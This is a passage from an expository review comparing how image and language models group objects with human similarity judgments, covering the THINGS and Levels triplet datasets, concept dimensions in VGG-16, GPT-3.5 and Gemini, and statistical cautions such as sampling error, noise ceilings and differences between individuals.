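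The ranking of networks also varied by concept. On vehicles, the ResNets trained with cosine softmax were the best without a probe, and the caption-trained networks were among the worst. The best ImageNet network also beat Google's very large classifier on tools, technology, paper and liquids. But when the team used regression to predict people's dimensions from the representations, the large classifier did better on all 45, including these. Its failures on tools and paper therefore probably came from how its representations weighted those concepts.

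On the sports and royal dimensions, however, the ImageNet networks still did much worse after probing than the networks with larger training sets, and the gap was wider than on any other dimension. This is possibly because related objects, such as a crown and a throne, can look nothing alike. A network that learns only to tell object classes apart has no need to connect them, whereas captions often mention related things together. Muttenthaler and colleagues' explanation, that these dimensions matter less in people's choices, can't be the whole reason, since the royal dimension ranks seventh of 45 in importance.

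Human disagreement doesn't explain these failures either. On triplets where VICE predicts that nearly everyone agrees, ImageNet networks and networks trained without labels still got 10 to 30 percent wrong. The caption-trained networks and Google's large classifier got almost none of these wrong, even without a probe. Most of their errors overall must therefore come from triplets on which people agree less, where the answer depends on how much weight each of several properties gets.

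### Visual and semantic dimensions

Mahner and colleagues inferred a separate list of dimensions for VGG-16, which shows what a network uses in place of human concepts. Their study appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences announced it in *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* (2025).

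The network's list of dimensions is about as long as people's, but the network's dimensions are mostly visual, while people's are mostly semantic. Visual dimensions describe how a thing looks, such as "round" or "white". Semantic dimensions describe what it is or does, such as "animal-related" or "fire-related". Many dimensions are a mixture. The difference helps to explain why the network's similarities correlate with people's at only 0.55.

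A network dimension can seem to match a human one but contain different things. VGG-16's version of "animal-related", for example, includes cages and mesh, perhaps because many of the animals in its training pictures were behind wire. Showing the network an empty cage would test whether it responds as if an animal were there. If it did, the grouping would be a conceptual defect. The Max Planck Society's summary of the study, *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, says that such differences affect AI's reliability. That is plausible, but comparing lists of dimensions can't establish it without tests of this kind.

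The study also weakens the case for using odd-one-out accuracy to measure agreement, because people and VGG-16 sometimes chose the same item for different reasons. In those cases, people could be relying on a semantic property and the network on a visual property that correlated with it.

Some matches also happen by chance. Chance agreement is 33 percent and the noise ceiling is about 67 percent, so a network that judged 55 percent of triplets for the same reasons as people and guessed on the rest would score about 52 percent, the same as VGG-16. VGG-16 could therefore have earned its score even if a large share of its judgments had nothing to do with people's.

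VGG-16 is a single network from 2014, and its visual bias may be stronger than that of later models. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier research in which ImageNet classifiers relied more on texture and less on shape than people do, and in which larger training sets reduced the reliance on texture. However, VGG-16's score without a probe in the 2022 comparison was among the highest for any ImageNet network, so many classifiers that agreed with people less often may have had the same bias.

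### Broad distinctions and category boundaries

A THINGS triplet usually contains three quite different objects, because the researchers drew the objects at random. It therefore rarely tests whether a model can tell one kind of dog from another, or where the model draws the line between two categories. *Levels*, the set of judgments that Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025, uses three types of triplet. Broad triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three pictures from the same category, and boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another.

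The team recruited 508 people online and kept the answers of 473, after removing those who failed easy check questions or often ran out of time. Each person judged 330 triplets, and each triplet went to five people. All the pictures came from ImageNet, which has many classes for dog breeds and bird species. To stop these from dominating, the team merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from those.

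A model's score is the percentage of triplets on which it picks the same item as the majority of the five people. For comparison, the first row gives the percentage on which one person agrees with the majority of the other four. None of the models in the table were adjusted toward human judgments.

| | How it learned | Broad | Fine-grained | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |
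| VGG-16 | ImageNet labels | 40.2 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| ViT-S (small) | ImageNet labels | 40.1 | 51.3 | 92.2 |
| ViT-B (medium) | ImageNet labels | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| ViT-L (large) | ImageNet labels | 35.5 | 40.8 | 93.7 |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0 | 49.4 | 70.4 |
| SigLIP | Matching pictures with captions | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 |
| DINOv1 | Pictures without labels | 52.4 | 62.9 | 90.1 |
| DINOv2 | More pictures without labels | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |

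ViT-L has the best score in the table at category boundaries and the worst on broad distinctions, where it barely beats guessing. It can tell nearly all the classes apart, but the way it groups them barely resembles the way people do. If anything, larger size makes this worse, since the small version of the same network does better than the large one on both broad and fine-grained triplets.

These results suggest why ImageNet accuracy had predicted so little in 2022. Training on labels penalizes a classifier for confusing a lizard with either a fern or a dog, but doesn't reward it for placing the lizard closer to the dog. ImageNet accuracy measures how well a network separates categories, while most THINGS triplets test the broad arrangement of categories, which this training ignores. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly conclude that standard training objectives don't adequately capture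 how categories fit into larger ones.

If training doesn't determine how a model arranges broad categories, superficial resemblance can, which is why ViT-B placed lizards near plants. Lampinen and Greff show a two-dimensional map of one classifier's representations, on which animals, food and furniture are mixed together and a buffalo, a spider and some grass are close neighbors. Such a map leaves out most of the variation in a representation, so neighbors on it may be far apart in the network. But comparisons with older human similarity ratings, which don't depend on a map, show the same weakness. For pairs of objects from many different categories, ViT-B's similarities correlated with people's at only 0.09, compared with 0.48 for DINOv2.

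The gap on broad triplets is also larger than it appears in the first row, because a model can match the majority more often than one person does, as the team's retrained models did.

The high boundary scores should be discounted somewhat, because the pictures and categories came from ImageNet, and networks trained on ImageNet labels had already been trained to separate those categories. That can't be the only reason for the high scores, since DINOv2 learned without labels from a different collection and still reached 89.7 percent. The two models trained on captions did worse than people at the boundaries, and CapPa's answer differed from the majority's on three triplets in ten. In the 2022 comparison, caption-trained networks had made almost no errors where people strongly agreed, so the 2022 result doesn't carry over to every kind of clear-cut triplet.

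The advantage of training on ImageNet may also have affected a test of whether better-chosen training data would help. Ecoset is a collection of pictures intended to make networks trained on it see more as people do. The 2022 comparison had found that it did the opposite, and Muttenthaler and colleagues report that Ecoset networks did worse on *Levels* too. But in their figures for four network designs and three types of triplet, training on Ecoset gave the lower score in six cases and the higher score in the other six. Ecoset training did better on broad triplets in three of the four designs and worse in three of the four at boundaries, where networks trained on ImageNet had the advantage.

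Fitting a linear transformation to the THINGS answers raised some models' scores on broad triplets far more than others'. SigLIP rose from 46.9 to 68.2 percent, CapPa from 43.0 to 66.7, and DINOv2 from 57.4 to 66.1, so their representations already contained the information needed for these broad distinctions. ViT-L rose only from 35.5 to 41.8 percent, and ViT-B from 36.1 to 41.0.

So reweighting was not enough for the ImageNet classifiers. However, the team had restricted the transformation to preserve each picture's nearest neighbors, and a less restricted one might have helped more.

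On fine-grained triplets, reweighting raised SigLIP's score by about four points but lowered ViT-S's by eight. The THINGS answers contain little information about differences within a category, so a transformation fitted to them can improve a model's broad groupings while making its finer ones worse. A disagreement map based on THINGS alone would not show that the finer groupings had become worse.

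*Levels* also records how long people took to answer, a rough sign of how hard they found the choice. The median was 2.0 seconds for boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds for broad ones. *Levels* compares these times with how evenly each model's probabilities were spread over the three possible answers. Depending on the model, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 on broad triplets and between 0.21 and 0.43 on boundary triplets. So when a model clearly favors one answer on a broad triplet, that is only weak evidence that people would find the choice easy. Anyone looking for flaws can't rely on the model's uncertainty to find the triplets on which it will differ from people.

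### Newer models

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accept pictures and text. They showed each model three pictures, asked which was least similar to the others, and told it to answer before explaining. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the majority on 55.0 percent of broad triplets, 58.8 percent of fine-grained ones and 89.2 percent of boundary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3, 61.3 and 89.9 percent.

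The team describes both models as especially weak on broad distinctions because they score below the retrained models. This is too harsh on Gemini 2.5 Pro if the standard is a single person. It scores 61.3 percent, compared with the 61.9 percent at which one person agrees with the others, and it scores higher than any unmodified image model in the table.

However, Gemini answered a prompt, so once it had recognized the objects, it could use everything it had learned about them. Its written answers could be sensible even if the part of the model that processes pictures groups lizards with ferns. The Gemini results are also not broken down by concept.

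More recent results cover embedding models, which produce representations that other software uses to search or sort. *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark published in November, tests models that represent both pictures and text. The models agreed with people 58.5 to 63.5 percent of the time when the comparisons involved only pictures. These figures can't be compared with the THINGS or *Levels* scores because the task is different and has its own noise ceiling.

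The differences between the models are too small to rank them. With only 100 picture comparisons, each rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is as large as the gap between the worst and best models.

For every model, agreement was lower when a comparison involved both pictures and text (51.5 to 56.1 percent over 672 comparisons) than for pictures alone, and it was lowest for text alone. Since the models all faced the same comparisons, some of this consistency may come from the items the researchers chose. But if the pattern holds more widely, a disagreement map made with pictures will understate how far such a model departs from people when someone searches for those pictures with words.

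## Where language models group things differently from people

Researchers can get a language model's similarity judgments by prompting it or by computing them from the activations in one of its layers. The two methods often give different results, so a difference between a model's judgments and people's may come from the model's concepts or only from the method used.

### Prompted answers and internal similarities

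*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared the two readouts in 32 open models of up to nine billion parameters. It used 2,539 anchored triplets of written words, each judged by at least 17 people. A model's score is the percentage of triplets on which it picks the same word as most people. Guessing would score 50 percent, because there are only two options. One person matches the majority 82 percent of the time on average.

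For the internal readout, the team fed a model one word at a time and recorded the list of numbers that represented it at each layer. They counted the option with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor as the model's choice. For the prompted readout, they asked the model which word was closer in meaning and told it to answer with one word. The table shows eight instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. Models without this training are called base models.

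| Model | Parameters | Internal (best layer) | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 80 | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 80 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 78 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 79 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 81 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 79 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 82 | 82 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 82 | 83 |

The prompted score rises steeply with model size, while the internal score barely changes. The smallest Qwen model arranges words internally about as people do, but its written answers are no better than chance. Four OpenELM models scored 77 to 81 percent internally but almost never produced a valid written answer.

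A model that scores 82 percent agrees with the majority as often as one person does, but it still differs from the majority on almost one triplet in five. The internal scores have a slight advantage because the team picked the best of many layers using the same triplets it was tested on. No single layer suited every model. Agreement rose steadily through most of the network in one model and peaked twice in another.

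Small technical choices can also change the similarity computed from a model's internal representations. Suppose a layer represents two words as (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98 because both have the same large first number. If every other word also has a first number near 10, that number doesn't help tell words apart. Subtracting the average across words leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Linhardt and colleagues subtracted the average at every layer, which usually raised agreement with people slightly.

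Prompts have their own weaknesses. In the original order of the word set, the option that most people prefer comes first in 70 percent of the triplets, so a model that tends to name the first option would look human-like. The team shuffled the order to address this, which made a large difference only for the smaller Qwen models. The wording of the prompt mattered more. When it contained only the question people had seen, most models scored close to zero because they didn't reply with a single word and the team counted their answers as invalid.

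The team suggests that internal agreement may set a rough upper limit on prompted agreement, but one of their results goes against this. They also tested two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the larger one scored 71 percent internally and 80 percent when prompted. A model that can reason at length may not need a layer in which similar words already lie close together. Both models started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, which might also explain the low internal score. But many newer models reason before answering, so judging them by their single-word representations could make them seem less human-like than their answers are.

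Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, made two tables of similarities among 48 objects for each model, one from its prompted odd-one-out choices and the other from cosines between its activations. The two tables correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which accepts pictures. Llama's two tables were about equally close to people's. Qwen2-VL's prompted table correlated with people's at 0.70, and its activation table at only 0.42. However, the activations came from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes pictures, whereas its prompted answers, like Gemini's, could also draw on what it had learned from text.

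Whether to judge a model's groupings by its activations or its written answers depends on how people will use the model. A search tool that ranks documents by cosine similarity will reproduce any bad groupings in the activations, even if the same model answers questions sensibly. For a chatbot, the written answers are the better guide, although they can fail to show a grouping that would affect the model in another task.

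### When the task changes the answer

Prompted answers also vary with the kind of question. In April 2023, Suresh and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the same three tasks they had used to map people's concepts of 30 tools and reptiles. GPT-3 listed each concept's features, then answered yes or no to whether each concept had each of the listed features. It also answered anchored triplets and rated the similarity of pairs from one to seven. The table shows the percentage of variation that each of GPT-3's maps shared with each human map.

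| GPT-3's map | People's feature lists | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| Triplets | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| Ratings | 32 | 14 | 51 |

The yes-or-no questions mattered for the result in the first row. GPT-3's raw lists contained errors, such as an anvil with wings, and the map made from those lists was less like people's.

People's three maps shared 72 to 96 percent of their variation, and Suresh and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 might lack the stable core of concepts that people have. They point out that a language model computes each word's representation from the text around it, so a new instruction can change the representation itself.

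Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that most of GPT-3's inconsistency came from its ratings. Its feature map and triplet map shared 72 percent of their variation, as much as the least similar pair of human maps, but its ratings map shared less than half of its variation with either of them. GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale.

Some of the other models they tested also had trouble with the format. The ratings from FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google model, didn't separate tools from reptiles. FLAN-UL2, another Google model, answered "Dangerous" when asked whether a caiman or a crocodile was more like a shovel. Asking models to reason step by step brought some of their maps closer to people's, but none became as consistent across tasks as people are.

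All these models are now old, and the study covered only 30 concepts, so its figures don't describe current systems. Its method is still useful for checking a suspicious grouping. If a model groups an alligator with a shovel in its ratings but not in its triplet choices or feature lists, the problem is probably how it uses the rating scale.

### Kind, association and size

Linhardt and colleagues also looked for triplets on which people largely agreed but every base model made the opposite choice. Given "cat", most people judged "meow" closer in meaning than "rat", while every base model chose "rat". For "dryer", people chose "lint" and the models chose "dishwasher". For "surfboard", people chose "pier" and the models chose "toothbrush". The team suggests that people sometimes choose by association, whereas models more often choose by type, but cautions that a few examples can't establish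 this.

Those choices came from activations, but Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, found a preference for type in prompted answers as well. They used 25 artifacts, such as balls, and 21 fruits or vegetables, all roughly spherical. The two groups cover about the same range of sizes, so an item's type doesn't reveal its size. People answered anchored triplets by either size or type. Three open models, with 9 to 27 billion parameters, did the same and also answered a neutral prompt that asked only which item was most similar.

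With the neutral prompt, the models' maps correlated at 0.71 to 0.79 with the map from people's kind judgments, but at only 0.50 to 0.57 with the map from people's size judgments. The models evidently compare things by kind unless prompted otherwise. The study compared the neutral answers only with human judgments of size or kind, so it doesn't show that the models differ from people, who might also favor kind if nobody told them what to compare.

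The difference was clearer when the prompt asked about size. The instruction made the models much better at choosing the item closer in size, but it didn't reliably make their maps more like people's size map. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.63 for the largest model, barely changed for the smallest, and fell from 0.57 to 0.34 for the third. This may be because people can't fully ignore kind when they judge size, while a model can. If so, the models became less human-like by following the instruction more strictly, which would hardly be a flaw.

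Studdiford and colleagues also tried to make the models judge similarity by size or kind by changing their activations instead of the prompt. One method copies an activation from a run with worked examples into a run without them. Another adds the average difference between the activations for two sets of examples. A third uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, so that researchers can strengthen one of them. All three methods led to fewer correct choices than a plain instruction. Even if researchers find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to size, they can't assume that the model uses it to judge similarity.

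### Concept dimensions in GPT-3.5 and Gemini

The studies described so far give overall scores or examples, but Du and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, June 2025) broke disagreement down by concept. They gave the 4.7 million THINGS triplets to GPT-3.5 as object names with short definitions, and to Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs. They then applied SPoSE to each model's answers and kept 66 dimensions, the same number as in the human data.

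The models' answers were inconsistent even though the team set the randomness of the output close to zero. The team gave each model 1,000 of the triplets 14 to 25 times and estimated a noise ceiling of 65.1 percent for GPT-3.5 and 73.8 percent for Gemini, compared with 67.2 percent for people. GPT-3.5 therefore contradicted itself about as often as people contradict one another. A single odd answer from such a model is weak evidence of a flawed concept, so researchers need to repeat the question or combine many triplets.

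Both models' dimensions preserved ordinary categories well. The team assigned each of 1,112 objects to one of 18 categories, such as tools or body parts, by finding the category whose average was closest. The assignment was correct for 83 percent of the objects with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78 percent with Gemini's and 87 percent with people's. Checking only these categories would have revealed little wrong with either model.

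The individual dimensions matched less closely. Of the 66 dimensions for each model, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with some human dimension. This threshold is lenient, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variation. Both models and humans had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics.

GPT-3.5 divided some human concepts more finely. It had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. Judging by the team's labels, about ten of GPT-3.5's dimensions concern kinds of food and drink, compared with three of the human dimensions. Gemini sometimes merged concepts instead. One of its dimensions, which the team labeled insect-related, combined parts of the human dimensions for animals and disgusting things.

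A single dimension for food explains most of people's choices, because three random objects seldom include both a fruit and a vegetable. GPT-3.5 splits food into finer dimensions, but this doesn't show that it knows more about food or that people can't tell fruit from vegetables. Because of the split, pairing its dimensions one-to-one with people's would make its concept of food look worse than it is.

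The models' choices also depended on fewer properties at a time. The team needed only three to eight dimensions per object to predict GPT-3.5's choices almost as well as the full set did, and two to ten for Gemini, but seven to thirteen for people. A model that relies on fewer properties may match people's choices on most triplets but not on those where a minor property, such as color, decides the answer.

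### What predicts agreement

Later in 2025, Studdiford and colleagues ran the larger comparison, which used anchored triplets for models and odd-one-out triplets for people. They prompted 77 open models with 35,000 triplets each, drawn from 128 THINGS concepts. They made a 30-dimensional map from each model's answers and used Procrustes R² to compare it with the map for people. The best model, an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.49.

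Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of agreement, even after the team accounted for other differences between the models. Larger models agreed more with people on average, but the number of parameters didn't improve the prediction once the analysis included network width and other properties. Models trained on pictures as well as text agreed slightly less after the same adjustments, although few of the 77 models were of this kind. Instruction-tuned models had a similar advantage on 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love", so the advantage isn't limited to physical objects.

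Instruction tuning might improve a model's concepts or only its ability to answer the question. Three models appear in base and tuned versions both in this study and in the one by Linhardt and colleagues, which measured agreement inside the network. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Model | Prompted map (R²), base | Prompted map (R²), tuned | Internal choices (%), base | Internal choices (%), tuned |
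|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.13 | 0.32 | 77 | 79 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.18 | 0.44 | 77 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.10 | 0.46 | 66 | 79 |

Although the two scales aren't comparable, much of the large improvement in the Gemma models' prompted maps probably came from answering better. Their internal choices were already close to people's before tuning and changed little. Qwen's internal score rose by 13 points, so tuning may have changed its concepts too. This is uncertain, because Linhardt and colleagues gave tuned models each word inside a chat message and base models the word alone.

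Studdiford and colleagues also followed a few models through successive stages of training. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, R² rose from 0.30 to 0.39 after training on example answers, then to 0.41 over two further stages, in which the model learned from preferences between answers and from rewards for correct ones. In the seven-billion-parameter version, R² rose from 0.18 to 0.36 over the first two of these three stages, then fell to 0.24 after the last. A developer who mapped disagreements before the final stage could therefore miss a change in how the model groups things, or in how it answers.

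### GPT-5.4 and a much simpler model

A later version of the study added GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that scores 90.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Among the open models, those with higher scores on this benchmark tended to agree more with people (a correlation of 0.74). GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some open models with much lower scores, though the team had expected it to show roughly how high agreement could go.

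This result parallels the finding that better image classifiers don't match people's judgments more closely. However, it comes from one proprietary model, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect that model's activations to see whether the difference lies in its concepts or in how it answered the prompt.

FastText's performance makes the result harder to interpret. This much smaller model represents each word as one fixed list of numbers, based on which words appear near it in ordinary text. It can't follow instructions or reason, yet its map agreed with people's notably well. Much of the agreement on this test may therefore reflect simple patterns of word use. If so, a high score is weak evidence that a model understands concepts as people do, and a low score from a much more capable model doesn't show that it understands them less.

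### Categories and words with several meanings

Studdiford and colleagues also found that the models agreed with people more on furniture and containers than on animals and food. This order was fairly consistent across models. It differs from the pattern in image models, whose representations contain a lot of the information behind people's judgments of animals and food.

The number of items in each category may explain some of this difference. The study's 128 concepts include seven containers, ten pieces of furniture, 20 animals and 31 foods. Procrustes R² measures how well one map fits another after rotation, and in 30 dimensions a few points are easy to line up even if the maps have little in common. If the team fitted each category separately, the small categories would have had an advantage. A fairer test would compare animals with a random sample of 20 foods, and containers with a random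 sample of seven pieces of furniture.

A model can also place items oddly without being wrong. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that in LLaMA3-70B, a large open model, human body parts lie closer to man-made objects than other animals do. People may think of a hand as part of an animal, but they may also connect it with the tools it holds, so only a comparison with human judgments could show whether the model differs from people here.

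For single words, agreement between models and people was higher for concrete things and typical members of a category, and lower for words with several meanings. Much of this last result may be due to the test, because people saw photographs that made the intended meaning clear, while the models saw only words. The concept list includes "mouse" as an animal, "bow" as a knot and "tank" as a military vehicle. A model that takes "mouse" to mean a computer accessory will group it with a computer screen, and people might do the same if they saw only the word.

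Giving models the definitions, as Du and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, would remove most of this ambiguity. If a model still grouped "mouse" with computer equipment when given the definition "a small rodent", that would be much stronger evidence of a flawed concept.

### Perceptual properties

The clearest recurring difference is in how things look and feel. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compared people's and language models' ratings of words. Models trained only on text recovered the non-sensorimotor features of human concepts but not the sensorimotor ones, which include what a thing looks, sounds or feels like and how people use their bodies to interact with it. Because the study used ratings, its results don't depend on the triplet format.

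The triplet data show the same weakness with color. Seven of people's 66 dimensions are labeled simply as colors, including white, red and black, but none of GPT-3.5's are. Du and colleagues describe a triplet in which people chose by redness, while GPT-3.5 chose by which objects were protective. When told to focus on color, GPT-3.5 made the same choice as people. It could evidently use color in that case but gave it little weight by default, much as the image model in the earlier example underweighted fur.

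The input was partly responsible, because a definition of an object rarely says what color it is. The team tested this with Llama 3.1, using its activations instead of prompts. The activations showed no clear color or spatial dimensions when the team gave the model definitions, but they did when the team gave it descriptions of the actual photographs. A model may therefore seem to lack a concept because its input left out the relevant information.

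That explanation doesn't work for Gemini, which was given the photographs. It had dimensions for shapes, crowded scenes and colorful things, and one that mixed plants with the color green, but none for white, red or black. This is roughly the reverse of VGG-16, whose dimensions are mostly visual. Training on text seems to make a model group things more by what they are or do than by how they look, and the photographs only partly offset this.

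The steering study suggests that models also group things by size differently from people, but this finding is less certain. With a neutral prompt, the models' answers resembled people's size judgments less than their kind judgments, and telling the models to use size didn't reliably close the gap. Unlike GPT-3.5 with the red objects, these models could answer accurately about size and still arrange the items differently from people.

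The preference for type over association also appears in both readouts, but there are few examples, and the steering study tested kind against size rather than association. By contrast, the failures of small models and much of the disadvantage of base models depend on prompting, and GPT-3's inconsistency came mainly from the rating scale. Agreement seemed low for animals and food, but these categories need a fairer test before they count as weak spots.

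For a language model with open weights, researchers can use these differences to decide what to investigate. If the model groups things differently from people in both its activations and its answers, and still does so when the prompt defines each word, ambiguity and format are unlikely to be the cause. If the difference appears only in the answers, a better prompt may remove it. With a proprietary model, outsiders can vary the prompt and the task but can't check the activations, so they will find it harder to tell a flawed concept from a bad answer.

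## When a disagreement is not a flaw in the model

Prompt wording, ambiguous words and rating scales can make a language model look less human-like than it is. Disagreement maps can also wrongly suggest flaws in both language and image models when the sample is small, people disagree with each other, the similarity formula ignores context, or the human grouping is worse than the model's.

### Sampling error

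Suppose a model agrees with people on 60 percent of triplets overall, but on only 55 percent of the 400 triplets that test one concept. The standard error of the 55 percent figure is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from 50.1 to 59.9 percent. This range just excludes 60 percent, so the concept would count as a weak spot in a test at the usual 5 percent level.

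A test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the concepts that have nothing wrong with them. If a map covers 45 concept dimensions, as in the 2022 comparison of image models, a model that was equally good at all of them would fail about two of the tests by chance (45 × 0.05 = 2.25) and have a 90 percent chance of failing at least one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less. With 45 concepts, the interval widens from ±4.9 points to ±8.1, and 55 percent is no longer clearly different from 60. To narrow it to ±5 points, researchers would need about 1,050 triplets per concept instead of 400.

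The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It uses each concept's p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Researchers rank the concepts from the smallest p-value to the largest and compare them with a rising threshold: 0.0011 for the first, 0.0022 for the second, and so on up to 0.05 for the forty-fifth. They flag every concept down to the last one that falls below its threshold. If the tests are independent, false alarms will make up no more than 5 percent of the flagged concepts on average. This suits a search for flaws better than Bonferroni, because a false alarm only creates some follow-up work, while a missed flaw may reach users.

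Both corrections assume that the standard errors are right, but the simple formula often makes them too small because it treats all 400 answers as independent. If 20 people gave 20 answers each, one person's habits affect 20 answers. Even a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person would widen the interval from ±4.9 points to about ±6.8. Researchers can allow for this with a bootstrap, in which they randomly resample people many times, keeping each person's answers together, and measure how much the score varies. The same problem arises if a few pictures appear in many of the triplets.

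The simplest safeguard is to test the flagged concepts again on new triplets. About two false alarms are expected among 45 concepts, and each has only about a one-in-twenty chance of failing a second test at the same significance level. The second result also gives a fairer estimate of the gap, because researchers picked the concept for its unusually low first score, which chance probably helped lower.

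### Triplets without a clear answer

A concept can also score badly because people don't agree about it. A noise ceiling for each concept would show this, but the THINGS dataset has repeated answers for only 1,000 triplets, or about 22 for each of the 45 dimensions. Anyone who wants to check a particular concept will usually have to collect more repeated answers.

One remedy is to drop the unclear triplets. *AlignFace* (2026) asked people which of two faces looked more similar to a third. It discarded triplets with fewer than three ratings and those on which 30 to 70 percent of people chose the same face. A triplet with three ratings is therefore kept only if all three people agree. But even if people in general are evenly split, three of them will agree a quarter of the time, so some unclear triplets get through. With 20 ratings, an evenly split triplet would pass only about 4 percent of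 the time.

In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) let people answer that they couldn't tell. Five people answered each question, and the team dropped any question where three or more chose this option. For the remaining questions, the team kept the full split of votes instead of only the majority's answer, so a model loses little for choosing the second most popular answer when the vote was close.

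Response times are an easier way to identify triplets that may be unclear. On the broad triplets in *Levels*, unmodified models' uncertainty barely correlated with response times. After Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained the models on human-like judgments using their method, AligNet, the correlations reached 0.48 to 0.51. The correlations probably rose because AligNet starts from the probability that VICE gives to each possible answer, so the retrained models can learn which choices people find close.

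A retrained model could therefore help find unclear triplets in sets that have no response times. However, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in people's times. Some of the rest may be unrelated to similarity, since people also slow down when a picture is cluttered or an object is unfamiliar. It is better to collect more human answers for slow triplets than to delete them as errors.

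*Aligned Machine*, the November 2026 benchmark of embedding models, shows how much people can disagree with each other about similarity. Its 115 volunteers saw two pairs of items at a time and chose the pair that was more similar. They gave 2,875 answers to 872 different comparisons. On the 161 comparisons that exactly two people answered, they agreed 52.8 percent of the time, and guessing would give about 50 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056. The test's design may be partly responsible, because it paired words at random, so volunteers probably often had to choose which of two unrelated pairs was slightly less unrelated.

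People also disagreed on all 75 of the comparisons with the most data, those with 11 or more answers. The average spread of votes matched a split of about 72 to 28, so the noise ceiling for those comparisons was at most about 72 percent. The seven text-only models agreed with people on 57 to 69 percent of text comparisons. The researchers conclude that embedding models are only partly aligned with people, but the best of these models may have had little room to improve.

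The lower scores for comparisons that mix pictures and text need similar caution. These 672 comparisons received 917 answers, or about 1.4 each, while the picture-only and text-only comparisons received nine or ten each. The benchmark scores models against the majority's answer, which for most of the mixed comparisons was one person's answer. One person's answer is harder to predict than the majority answer of a larger group, so having so few answers may explain some of the models' apparent weakness at matching pictures with words.

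### Whose judgments count

Two people who disagree about a triplet may each be consistent, but discarding unclear triplets treats their disagreement as noise. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested for this consistency in ten public datasets. In one, 504 people chose the odd one out from three faces. A model of the average person predicted 58.8 percent of an individual's choices. A model adjusted to that individual using 20 of their answers predicted 65.0 percent of the rest. The adjusted model also did better than the average one on faces the person had never judged. The differences between people were therefore stable enough to learn from a few minutes of answers.

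For faces, Higashi could explain the differences between people by assuming that everyone uses the same dimensions but weights them differently. An average is then roughly right for most people. People differed more about art. When they rated how much they liked artworks, 28 percent differed from the population as a whole in whether they preferred abstract or figurative work, so an average would get that preference backwards for them. These were ratings of beauty, and similarity judgments may not divide people as sharply.

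This minority was much smaller when a different group rated the same artworks. A developer who repeats a test to rule out sampling error should therefore recruit new people as well as draw new triplets. Balancing the sample by demographic group may not be enough, because Higashi's estimates of people's tastes did not reflect their reported demographics.

Pooling answers can create a pattern that no individual shares. Suppose people rank pictures A, B and C by their similarity to a reference picture. From most to least similar, a third of them rank the pictures A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then judge A more similar than B, two thirds judge B more similar than C, and two thirds judge C more similar than A. The majority judgments are therefore inconsistent, even though each person's are consistent. A model that gives each picture one similarity score has to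 disagree with the majority on at least one of the three comparisons. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in a large set of pooled image judgments could arise in this way. The data didn't record which answers came from the same person, so this explanation is hard to check directly.

Larger groups, such as speakers of different languages, also differ in what they judge similar. The 2023 survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues describes a comparison of 1,010 word meanings in 41 languages. Words for numbers and family relations had similar neighbors in most languages, but words for natural kinds and common actions matched much less well. The THINGS answers all came from workers in the United States, so a multilingual model compared with a map based on them could appear wrong about plants or animals when speakers of another language would agree with it.

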